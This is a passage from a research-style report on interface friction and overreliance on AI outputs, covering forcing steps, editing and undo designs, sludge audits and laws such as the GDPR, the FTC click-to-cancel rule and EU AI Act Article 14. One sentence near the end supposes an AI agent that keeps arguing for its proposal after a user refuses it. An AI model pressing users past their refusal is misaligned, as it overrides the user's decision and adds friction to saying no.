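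Having people answer before they see the AI's output doesn't fit this pattern. It should add more checking than any other design, yet it brought no measurable benefit in either medical trial, and it was the only design in the chatbot study that didn't improve recall. This may be because all the effort comes before the output appears, which leaves accepting it as easy as ever. Chen and Gero suggest something similar about their version, in which people contributed an idea and could then adopt the AI's finished prose.

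It may therefore be better to judge a design by whether people still have something to work out after they see the AI's output. Having people answer first would meet this test if the software then highlighted where their answer differed from the AI's and asked them about the evidence on that point. Requiring a reason for accepting the output would also come at the right time, after people have seen it, but none of these trials tested this. The closest evidence is from the antibiotic trial, in which a request for a reason reduced inappropriate prescribing.

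### Habituation

Any added step could become less effective once people get used to it, which may have happened with the permission prompts that Anthropic's testers answered. The studies of extra clicks, chatbots and planning panels tested friction in a single session, so they can't show whether its effects would last through a month of daily use.

The heart-sound trial gives a little evidence against rapid habituation. Half of the participants judged 40 recordings themselves before seeing the AI's verdict, and their own judgements did not get worse. A task that requires a real answer may hold attention better than a button people can press without reading, but 40 recordings is a small number compared with a year of hospital work.

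One response to the problem is to use friction rarely and only where errors are serious. In the office example, if an error did ten times as much damage, it would be worth spending about three and a half minutes on a check instead of 18 seconds, which is enough time for a demanding step. This approach requires software that can identify risky outputs. The side effect in biology also suggests that friction aimed at some tasks can change behaviour on others.

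Friction can also be temporary. The planning panels took more than 11 extra minutes on one task, and some of their benefit carried over to the next task, which took almost no extra time. Kewenig and colleagues tested this only within one session, but people have little time to grow used to a step that is removed once they have learned the habit.

Varying the form of the step might keep it noticeable, but people then have to learn each new form. Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026), in *Drag or Traction*, gave six designers a different kind of friction in each of three tasks. One designer coped with the first two kinds but gave up on the third, saying "This is where I would tap out". All six had the three kinds in the same order, so the cause could have been tiredness, the change of form or the difficulty of the third kind.

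### Workarounds and rejection

Some users also get past a step without doing the thinking. The chatbot with a 20-word minimum had a filter against repeated text, but one participant still met the minimum by padding prompts with strings of single letters, and another by pasting in the AI's earlier replies. Kewenig and colleagues found a related habit even without such a step. On the second brief, 40 percent of participants copied much of the task's wording into their prompts, despite a bonus for the best work.

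Designers can respond with stricter filters, but users may find new ways around them. Asking for something that improves the result is more promising, because it gives people a reason to do it properly. For example, a person who tells the AI who the reader is gets a more suitable draft. The participants who disliked the minimum word count thought the result was not worth the effort, and one complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

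Many people dislike the steps even when they help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found low ratings in 2021, and newer work has found them again. The planning panels improved the briefs but lowered the AI's ratings. Kewenig and colleagues also cite a 2026 comparison of forcing steps for AI-written plans, in which the step that reduced overreliance most was not the one people found most helpful.

The six designers in the study reacted quite differently to the same friction. They spent seven minutes on each of four product ideas for students. For the first idea, the AI's suggestions appeared as normal. For the others, the software hid every second word, showed the words slowly one at a time, or described the idea in a cryptic metaphor. Because the task length was fixed, the study does not show how much time the friction added.

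One designer treated the metaphors as a "mini-game", and another used the slow display to come up with their own ideas. A third already skimmed AI text for keywords and barely noticed the missing words. A fourth, who had copied the AI's text word for word in the normal version, rejected all three kinds of friction as "just annoying". Kocaballi and colleagues conclude that the people who most need friction may be the least likely to accept it. A study of six people can't establish this, but it fits the smaller gains found in 2021 among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

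People may notice the effort a step takes more easily than the improvement it brings, so low ratings don't prove that the step is sludge. But frustration and lost time still matter, and users who find a tool tiresome may switch to another. Kocaballi and colleagues therefore recommend explaining what the friction is for and letting people turn it off.

Chen and Gero also favour friction that users can choose to turn on. One of their participants had already settled on an argument and wanted supporting facts, so the chatbot's questions only got in the way. They cite ChatGPT's Study Mode as a sign of demand for optional friction. OpenAI introduced it in July 2025 to take users through a problem step by step instead of giving the answer. Optional friction works for students who want to learn, but it offers less protection in a hospital or a bank, where an employee in a hurry can turn it off and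 a patient or customer bears the loss. Employers there have a better case for making the friction mandatory, provided they have evidence that it catches errors.

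## Designs that make editing and overriding cheaper

When an employer makes a pause or a question mandatory, people face it on every output, including the correct ones. The designs below instead narrow the gap in effort between accepting and overriding by making mistakes easier to find, easier to fix, or both.

### Accepting part of a draft

Word processors have long let people accept tracked changes one at a time, and some code editors let programmers accept a suggestion by the word or line. Usage records may not show whether this helps. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) describes suggestions that developers accept with one keystroke and can then edit. The logs record only whether developers accepted a suggestion, so a developer who accepts ten lines and rewrites eight of them is still counted as accepting it.

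An email experiment in *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) comes closer to a test. In it, 126 people each answered nine emails on their phones. They wrote three replies without AI, three with an AI that drafted the whole message, and three with a tool that let them tap a sentence in the incoming email and accept or type an answer to just that sentence. Each email came with a briefing that the AI never saw, for instance that the user was busy on the date of a school reunion, so the researchers could see whether people sent unsuitable text because it was convenient.

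| | No AI | Whole draft | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per reply (minutes) | 3.20 | 2.03 | 2.95 |
| Replies that missed a key fact from the briefing | 13% | 18% | 23% |

Working sentence by sentence took almost as long as writing by hand and led to the most omissions. It gave people more places to disagree with the AI, but they made no edits to 92 percent of the sentences they accepted. They may also have overlooked facts that the sender didn't ask about in any single sentence of the incoming email.

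The instructions people gave the AI beforehand mattered more. When they gave none, 49 percent of its full replies missed a key fact. Users of the whole-draft version sent 78 percent of their replies without editing them by hand, but in 82 percent of cases they had typed an instruction before seeing a draft. A short instruction such as "can't make Thursday" is probably the easiest override, because the user never has to find and remove the wrong sentence.

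### Marking the passages to check

A tool can also point to the parts of an output most likely to need changing. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with 30 programmers, who had up to ten minutes to fix each of three flawed programs written by a 2022 AI model. One version of the tool highlighted the words and symbols that the model had rated least probable. Another highlighted those that other programmers had changed when correcting the same code.

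Highlights based on edits worked better. Programmers using them took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 9.6 minutes with the probability highlights and 9.3 with none, although only the difference from the probability highlights was clearly significant. Their code passed 50 percent of the tests, compared with 30 percent with the probability highlights and 38 percent with none, but with so few people these differences could be due to chance. Some programmers found the probability highlights distracting, and one called them "noise".

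Marking some passages could lead people to neglect the rest, but the experiment shows little sign of this. The programmers kept 87 percent of the unmarked code in the edit-based version. In the version without highlights they kept 79 percent of all the code, but that figure includes the faulty parts. Leaving those out, a rough calculation from the study's averages gives about 87 percent there too. The experiment tested a best case, because the highlights were copied from the edits of people who had already fixed the code, and a real tool would have to predict those edits.

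*U-Lens* (2026) tested a tool that predicts which passages of a long AI-written text are doubtful. Each of 18 people checked five statements in each of two texts. One text came with a ranked list of doubtful passages and the reasons for doubt, and the other had a label on every sentence showing how well supported it was likely to be. People took an average of 22.3 minutes with the list and 28.8 with the labels, and they used 0.13 of their five checks on statements without errors, compared with 1.75 with the labels. They judged 72.5 percent of the checked statements correctly with the list and 62.5 percent with the labels, which was not a significant difference. The list saved people time in deciding what to check, but there is less evidence that it helped them judge those statements correctly.

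Participants showed signs of neglecting the unmarked text. One admitted, "I did not read the unmarked content very carefully". *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a similar way of estimating doubt, warns that users may reasonably assume that someone has checked it. Its estimates of doubt are lowest when a model gives the same false answer every time, so the most confident errors would be in the unmarked text that people skip. In the cost model, marking lowers the checking cost *v* but may also lower *d*, the chance that a check catches the error.

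### Showing sources beside claims

Links to sources made people somewhat better at judging an AI's answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the AI gave an answer without an explanation, adding three links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78 to 68 percent and raised agreement with right ones from 67 to 73 percent. People still accepted most wrong answers, though, and clicked on a link in only 22 to 28 percent of cases. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people left the citation unchecked in 72 of 96 cases where the answer had only one.

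A user given a link still has to open the page and find the relevant line. Showing that line next to the claim would save this work, but it could also make the claim look more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and some saw the supporting facts highlighted. The highlights cut the time per answer by nearly a quarter, but students who had them recognised 84 percent of the correct answers and only 55 percent of the incorrect ones. The highlights tended to make students accept an answer. In the maze experiments, by contrast, the display that made the AI's mistakes obvious eliminated overreliance, so evidence is most useful if it looks different when the answer is wrong.

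The largest experiment on sources provides little evidence about checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer. Some versions included source icons or a confidence rating, and these additions had small effects on how accurate the answer seemed. On average, people rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. But a screenshot has no working links, so the icons could make an answer look better supported without making it easier to check.

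### Offering more than one answer

If a tool drafts only a reply that accepts a call on Thursday, a user who wants to decline has to think of the alternative. If it also drafts a reply that declines, the user can tap that one instead. The sentence-by-sentence email tool offered six suggestions, two per page. Because its AI tended to generate positive replies, the tool was designed to show one positive and one negative reply on the first page where possible. A third of the suggestions that people accepted came from the second or third page, so they would not have seen those suggestions if the tool had offered only the first two.

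However, reading the options takes time. In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023), 120 people answered three letters from voters. Those who used an older AI that offered five versions of a sentence at a time took 15.8 minutes on average. People without AI took 16.4 minutes, and those who got a whole draft took 8.5. Without the time spent choosing, the group with sentence suggestions would have taken 11.9 minutes, so choosing used up most of the time that the suggestions saved.

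Extra options also help little if they differ only in wording. The analysts in the farming experiment would have gained more from seeing the other method and the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested something similar with people who could not verify the AI's answers themselves. Showing them the AI's reasoning or an explanation could make wrong answers harder to detect. False trust was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer, and they were still good at telling right answers from wrong ones. This suggests offering a second option only where experts could disagree.

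### Plans that users can edit

Users of Claude Code reject 39 percent of its plans. When a plan is editable, users can fix it instead of sending it back. *Magentic-UI* (2025) presents an agent whose users can edit the plan before it starts and take over parts of the work later. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a shared document, where a researcher and an agent can both edit and carry out the steps. Participants who tried Magentic-UI valued planning with the agent, and several wanted it to ask before making payments. Their comments show that people like this kind of control, but not that it improves results.

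In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, through six simulated errands such as booking a flight. A random half could edit the agent's plans, and a random half could correct each action as the agent carried it out. Three of the plans were sound and three had flaws.

Most people with access to the editor used it, and on average they made the plans slightly worse. All three sound plans got worse. In the alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded in 89 to 95 percent of cases when people couldn't edit the plan, and in 75 to 82 percent when they could. Editing improved one flawed plan, which had combined two currency transactions into one step. The agent never completed that task with the original plan, but it did in 10 to 13 percent of cases when people could edit the plan. Of the other two flawed plans, one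 got worse and the other didn't change significantly.

The editor made plans easy to change, but people still had to recognise a bad one. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79 and 97 percent trusted each flawed plan. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate, and it increased the mental demand and frustration they reported. Today's agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so people editing them have fewer errors to fix and more good steps they could damage.

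In a study by He and colleagues, correcting the agent during the work helped with one task, a trip to Japan, but had no consistent benefit across the others. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded in 3 to 6 percent of cases when it worked alone and in 22 to 23 percent when people could step in. Stepping in may have helped here because a wrong itinerary is easier to spot than a flaw in an abstract plan.

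### Whether a small edit corrects anything

People may want to edit an output for reasons other than accuracy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' percentiles on a maths test. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was off by 17.5 points on average. In the first experiment, 32 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 76 percent when they could adjust each one by up to 10 points.

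The size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people, 47 percent of those who couldn't adjust the model chose to use it, compared with 71 percent of those who could adjust it by up to 10 points, 71 percent with a limit of 5 and 68 percent with a limit of 2. A 2-point adjustment could correct only a small part of the average error, which was 17.5 points.

A third experiment compared the accuracy of the methods, after participants had tried one and seen how well it did.

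| Method people chose | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 points | 17.9 |
| Model, unchanged | 18.2 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts | 24.5 |

Small adjustments made almost no difference to accuracy, and unlimited ones seem to have made the forecasts worse. People picked their method from a list, so those who picked different methods may have differed in other ways. But Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to lists that offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment made better forecasts. Allowing small edits helped mainly because fewer people fell back on their own, less accurate forecasts.

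Being able to edit the forecasts also improved people's opinion of the model. For the second round, 30 percent of those who had been able to edit chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who hadn't been able to. In these experiments, a small edit mostly made people comfortable with the output and did little to correct it.

That is a good outcome when the software is better than the person, as it was here. But the same effect could be harmful if the draft contains a serious error, because someone who has reworded the greeting may feel they have reviewed the whole text. Employers should therefore not treat the number of edits as evidence that someone checked the draft.

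Edits also start from what the AI has written, and making editing easier does not reduce that influence. Participants who saw the model's forecast first and could change it freely ended up 8 points away from it on average, while those who forecast without seeing it were 19 points away.

### Undo

An undo button lets people decide whether to keep an output after seeing its result, when some errors are easier to notice. Suppose the worker in the office example can take back a reply after seeing its effect. As before, 5 percent of drafts are wrong. If the worker notices four out of five errors in the result, and restoring the earlier state adds 10 seconds to the 300 seconds for a rewrite, checking beforehand is no longer worthwhile. Ten errors per 1,000 drafts remain, the same as with checking, but the average per draft falls from 51 seconds to 31.

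Undo works only if the result reveals the error in time. A worker who expects to notice four out of five errors but actually notices one in five will stop checking and let through 40 errors per 1,000 outputs. Undo may therefore create false confidence, especially when the harm appears late or in someone else's work. For example, a colleague may already have acted on a wrong figure by the time its author restores the old version.

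Undo can't reverse a payment or take back a message that someone has read. But Anthropic estimates that few agent actions are irreversible, so undo could replace approval for most actions. It could not replace approval for payments and outgoing emails, which some participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted to approve.

### An email tool, redesigned

A shop might handle customers' messages with a tool that files notes of phone calls, answers questions about deliveries and drafts refund offers. The table gives illustrative estimates of how long each step takes once the worker has read the customer's message. For comparison, people in the email experiment spent an average of 26 seconds on the screen with the incoming email and 17 seconds on the editing screen.

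| Output | Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call note (low stakes, reversible) | Accept | Click Save (1 s) | None, because the note saves itself (0 s) |
| Call note | Check | Compare with the recording (20 s) | The same, if a doubt arises later (20 s) |
| Call note | Change | Fill in a correction form (120 s) | Edit the note or restore the old version (15 s) |
| Delivery date (medium stakes, irreversible) | Accept | Click Send (1 s) | Click Send (1 s) |
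| Delivery date | Check | Find the order in another window (20 s) | Compare with the order shown beside the date (6 s) |
| Delivery date | Change | Delete, retype and reread (60 s) | Pick the right date from the order (10 s) |
| Refund offer (high stakes, irreversible) | Accept | Click Send (1 s) | Confirm refund, replacement or refusal, then send (5 s) |
| Refund offer | Check | Open the order and the refund policy (60 s) | Compare with the relevant lines of both (25 s) |
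| Refund offer | Change | Rewrite the message (300 s) | Choose another outcome and read the new draft (40 s) |

Undo is enough for the call note, because a mistake in it does little harm and the next person to open the record can correct it. The refund offer comes with three options because reasonable people could disagree about the outcome. The delivery reply needs only one draft, since the order shows the right date.

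Suppose that a wrong delivery date takes half an hour to sort out and that a check catches four out of five errors. With the old tool, checking saves time overall only if more than 1.4 percent of drafts are wrong. The new tool lowers that threshold to 0.4 percent. If 1 percent are wrong, a worker trying to minimize total time would send every draft unchecked with the old tool, and 10 wrong replies per 1,000 would go out. With the new tool, the worker would check every draft, and 2 wrong replies per 1,000 would go out. The average time per reply, including time spent sorting out wrong dates, would fall from 19 seconds to 11.

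Quicker checking accounts for nearly all of this. If the designers improved only the editing step, the break-even point would fall only from 1.44 to 1.40 percent. Easier editing matters more when other people bear the loss. A worker who personally loses only 50 seconds to a wrong date has no selfish reason to spend 60 seconds correcting it, even after noticing it, but does have a selfish reason to spend 10.

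The redesign could also let more errors through. Suppose that 5 percent of the replies are wrong, and that half of the errors have nothing to do with the date, such as ignoring a question about a damaged parcel. With the old tool, the worker reads the whole reply and lets through 10 errors per 1,000 replies. If the worker now just compares the dates and presses Send, 30 get through. The tool should therefore also show each of the customer's questions beside the sentence that answers it, and leave a gap where there is no answer. Before adopting the redesign, the shop could plant both kinds of error in a sample of drafts and count how many its staff catch with each version.

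## Effort audits and legal rules on equal effort

A shop can measure the result of its design by planting errors and counting how many its staff catch. It can also measure the effort each step takes, which Sunstein called a sludge audit. Public bodies already run these audits on their own procedures. Some consumer laws go further and require two opposite actions to be equally easy.

### How a sludge audit works

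The OECD's *Fixing frictions* draws good-practice principles from ten case studies to help governments make Sunstein's audits a normal part of designing public services. Shahab and Lades set out a procedure for such audits, but Atzori (2025) objects in *Measuring Administrative Friction* that the procedure neither measures how bad the sludge is nor sets a threshold for excessive friction.

Atzori's own version has five steps:

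1. Split the process into the actions it requires.
2. Estimate how long each action takes.
3. Estimate the costs, including what people could otherwise have done with the time.
4. Estimate the stress, if necessary.
5. Identify actions that the organisation can simplify, digitise or drop.

For the last step, Atzori proposes a test. An action should go if

Δ(*TC* + *OC*) − Δ*E* > 0

The first term is the saving in transaction costs (such as time, fees and worry) and opportunity costs. Δ*E* is the loss of efficiency, for example through more errors. Checking an applicant's identity is justified friction because it prevents fraud, but making people hand in documents in person when they could send them electronically is sludge.

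The test works only if the auditor can express errors in the same units as time and money. Atzori also concedes that estimating the loss may be speculative without a controlled experiment. One remedy is to drop a step for a while and see whether anything goes wrong.

### Auditing an AI tool

An audit of an AI tool has to cover the steps for accepting an output as well as those for overriding it. Suppose an insurer's software recommends decisions on claims, and a handler accepts or overrides each one. The auditors mix 100 recommendations they know to be wrong into a set of closed claims, time the handlers and note the step at which each correction stops. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

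| Step | Median time (seconds) | Corrections still under way (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept: press Accept | 2 | – |
| Check: read the claim file | 90 | 60 |
| Override: choose a reason | 10 | 60 |
| Override: type an explanation | 120 | 53 |
| Override: attach evidence | 50 | 45 |
| Override: answer the supervisor's questions | 20 | 45 |

Overriding takes 200 seconds and accepting takes 2, a ratio of 100 to 1. If the supervisor takes a day to reply, the auditors should report that delay separately, because the handler can do other work in the meantime.

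The last column is more useful than the ratio. Handlers left 55 errors uncorrected. In 40 of these cases they never started an override, because they didn't check, missed the error or trusted the software. In the other 15 they started one and gave up. A shorter form could prevent many of the 15 abandoned overrides but would do little about the other 40 errors, except by making checks slightly more worthwhile.

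The insurer can then apply Atzori's test to the evidence step. Dropping the step would save about 38 minutes over the 45 completed overrides and might let handlers complete the eight corrections they abandoned at that point. If wrongly accepting or wrongly overriding an output wastes half an hour, the step is worth keeping only if it prevents more than nine mistaken overrides in the same set of claims.

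The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought similar figures for subscriptions in a request for public comments, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). It asked how long people take to sign up and to cancel, including time spent waiting for a representative, and how often they try to cancel and fail. It asked for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as well as the average. An audit of an AI tool should report these too, because a form that takes an experienced handler two minutes may take a new one ten.

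### What the ratio misses

The ratio of override time to acceptance time would make a bad target for a contract or regulation, even though a single number is easy to write into one. The insurer could halve the ratio by adding a two-second confirmation to every acceptance, without making overrides any easier. The difference between the two times, 198 seconds here, is harder to manipulate in this way.

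Neither figure includes checking time. If the software showed the relevant policy line beside each recommendation and cut checking from 90 seconds to 30, the ratio would still be 100 to 1, even though checking time usually matters more than override time in the cost model.

The ratio also doesn't show how much of the 200 seconds is sludge. If recording a decision took handlers 60 seconds before the software was introduced, the insurer has to justify only the other 140. A low ratio doesn't guarantee independent judgement either, since the analysts in the farming experiment usually followed the agent even though overriding it probably took little work.

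### Refusing cookies in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires that it be "as easy to withdraw as to give consent" to the use of personal data. The French data protection regulator, CNIL, holds that refusing at the outset must be just as easy, because consent is not freely given if refusing is harder.

The advertising industry disputed this reading. Adrien Thil, an executive at the advertising technology firm Smart, said in AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Bristles At The CNIL's Consent Recommendations* that the GDPR contains no notion of perfect symmetry between choices. Bird & Bird's *CNIL continues to crumble cookies* warned that regulators in other EU countries might not share the French view. It also noted that CNIL accepts a "continue without accepting" button as an alternative to "refuse all", so the accept and refuse buttons need not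 match even in France.

In December 2021, CNIL fined Google €150 million for requiring an extra click to refuse cookies, and also fined Facebook €60 million. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google then changed its banner across the EU. Facebook's owner, Meta, made similar changes outside France.

Other websites have moved more slowly. Dimova and colleagues replayed archived copies of 11,364 European sites and found that compliance, measured by whether a site had a "reject all" button, rose from 2.94 percent in 2018 to 30.66 percent in 2024. Compliance was higher where regulators had done more to enforce and explain the rules. One of the researchers works at CNIL. The method detected only about half of the banners that a manual check did, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

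*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), a monthly audit of 2,400 sites, found that "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common after enforcement (95 percent confidence interval 6.8 to 11.7), with no sign that the rise began earlier. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that enforcement changes designs.

There is less evidence on what people then chose. According to the news service MLex, CNIL's surveys show that the share of users who manage or refuse cookies roughly doubled to around 40 percent after CNIL issued guidelines in 2020, and has stayed fairly stable since. In December 2024, 63 percent said they tended to accept cookies and 37 percent that they generally refused. The rise of about 20 points is close to the 22-point effect of hiding the reject button in the browser-extension experiment. But the surveys rely on self-reports, and awareness of cookies grew over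 the same period. In June 2022, 52 percent knew exactly what the recent rule changes were, up from 44 percent in November 2020, according to CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023).

### Cancelling subscriptions in the United States

In October 2024, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule, which required a way to cancel a subscription that was "at least as easy to use" as the way to sign up. A federal appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before the compliance date. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires when a rule's economic impact exceeds $100 million. The court ruled entirely on procedural grounds, so it did not reject the idea of equal effort.

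The FTC started again in March 2026 by requesting comments on whether to bring back any of the rule. It was receiving more than 90 complaints a day about subscriptions and similar offers in 2025, compared with at least 33 in late 2020. A 2010 federal law requires online sellers to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges, but doesn't require stopping them to be as easy as signing up. About 30 states have adopted their own versions of click-to-cancel, according to Skadden's *New York City's Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026).

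The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026), which has applied since 1 October 2026, requires businesses to make cancelling as easy as signing up and possible through the same medium. A company that takes orders online therefore can't insist on a telephone call. Fines run from $525 for a first violation to $3,500 for a third. A business must also refund whatever it charged after the customer first tried to cancel, which removes much of the profit from delaying cancellations.

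The rule still lets a company offer a discount to a customer who is leaving, as long as the offer doesn't obstruct or unreasonably delay the cancellation. An AI agent that defends its proposal after a user refuses it raises a similar problem, because a new argument may be useful to the user but having to refuse three times adds friction.

### A right to override an AI

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits, so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. The design must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

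These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

Article 14 does not limit how much effort an override may take. The insurer's 200-second form would seem to satisfy it as well as a single Reject button, because the handler can reverse the recommendation with either. Being aware of automation bias is little help to a handler who has no time to read the file.

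The article addresses effort in one situation, by making accepting harder. With some exceptions, an organisation can't act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, until at least two people have separately verified it. Elsewhere, the Act requires organisations to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, which a court might interpret as including enough time. The postponement also gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards on how providers can comply, which could require providers to measure how long accepting and overriding each take.

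Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has barred health insurers from letting an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may do so, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. That seems to rule out batch denials like Cigna's. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and an insurer could give its doctors a daily target so high that agreeing with the software is the only practical option.

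### The case against requiring equal effort

Lawmakers could try to close this gap by applying the consent standard to AI, so that overriding an output had to be as easy as accepting it. If overriding includes writing something better, no design can make the two equal by making overrides easier. In the office example, the employer could equalise them only by making workers wait about five minutes to accept each draft. That would add about 83 hours of waiting per 1,000 drafts and defeat the purpose of the tool.

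This problem doesn't arise with cookie banners and subscriptions, because people who refuse or cancel don't have to produce anything. The law also treats their choice as decisive, so it can't be wrong in the relevant sense. A rule that made every override of an AI output easier would encourage mistakes like those of the bail judges as well as corrections.

A rule that accepting and overriding an AI output must take the same number of clicks would be easy to enforce but would miss much of the problem. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command at a prompt that would meet this rule.

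These objections are convincing against a general duty of equal effort, but a narrower rule could avoid them. Rejecting an output can take one click even when writing a replacement takes five minutes. A rule could require a Reject button beside the Accept button, and forbid any form, delay or approval that applies only to rejections unless the organisation has evidence that the requirement prevents more harm than it causes. The insurer would then have to justify nearly all of its 200 seconds, because rejecting a recommendation to deny a claim just means paying the claim.

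The benefit would probably be modest. In the insurance example, such a rule could directly fix at most 15 of the 55 uncorrected errors. Correcting most of the other 40 depends on how easily handlers can check a recommendation and how much time they have. Legislators would find those factors harder to regulate, because the quickest way to check a claim differs from the quickest way to check a scan or a line of code.
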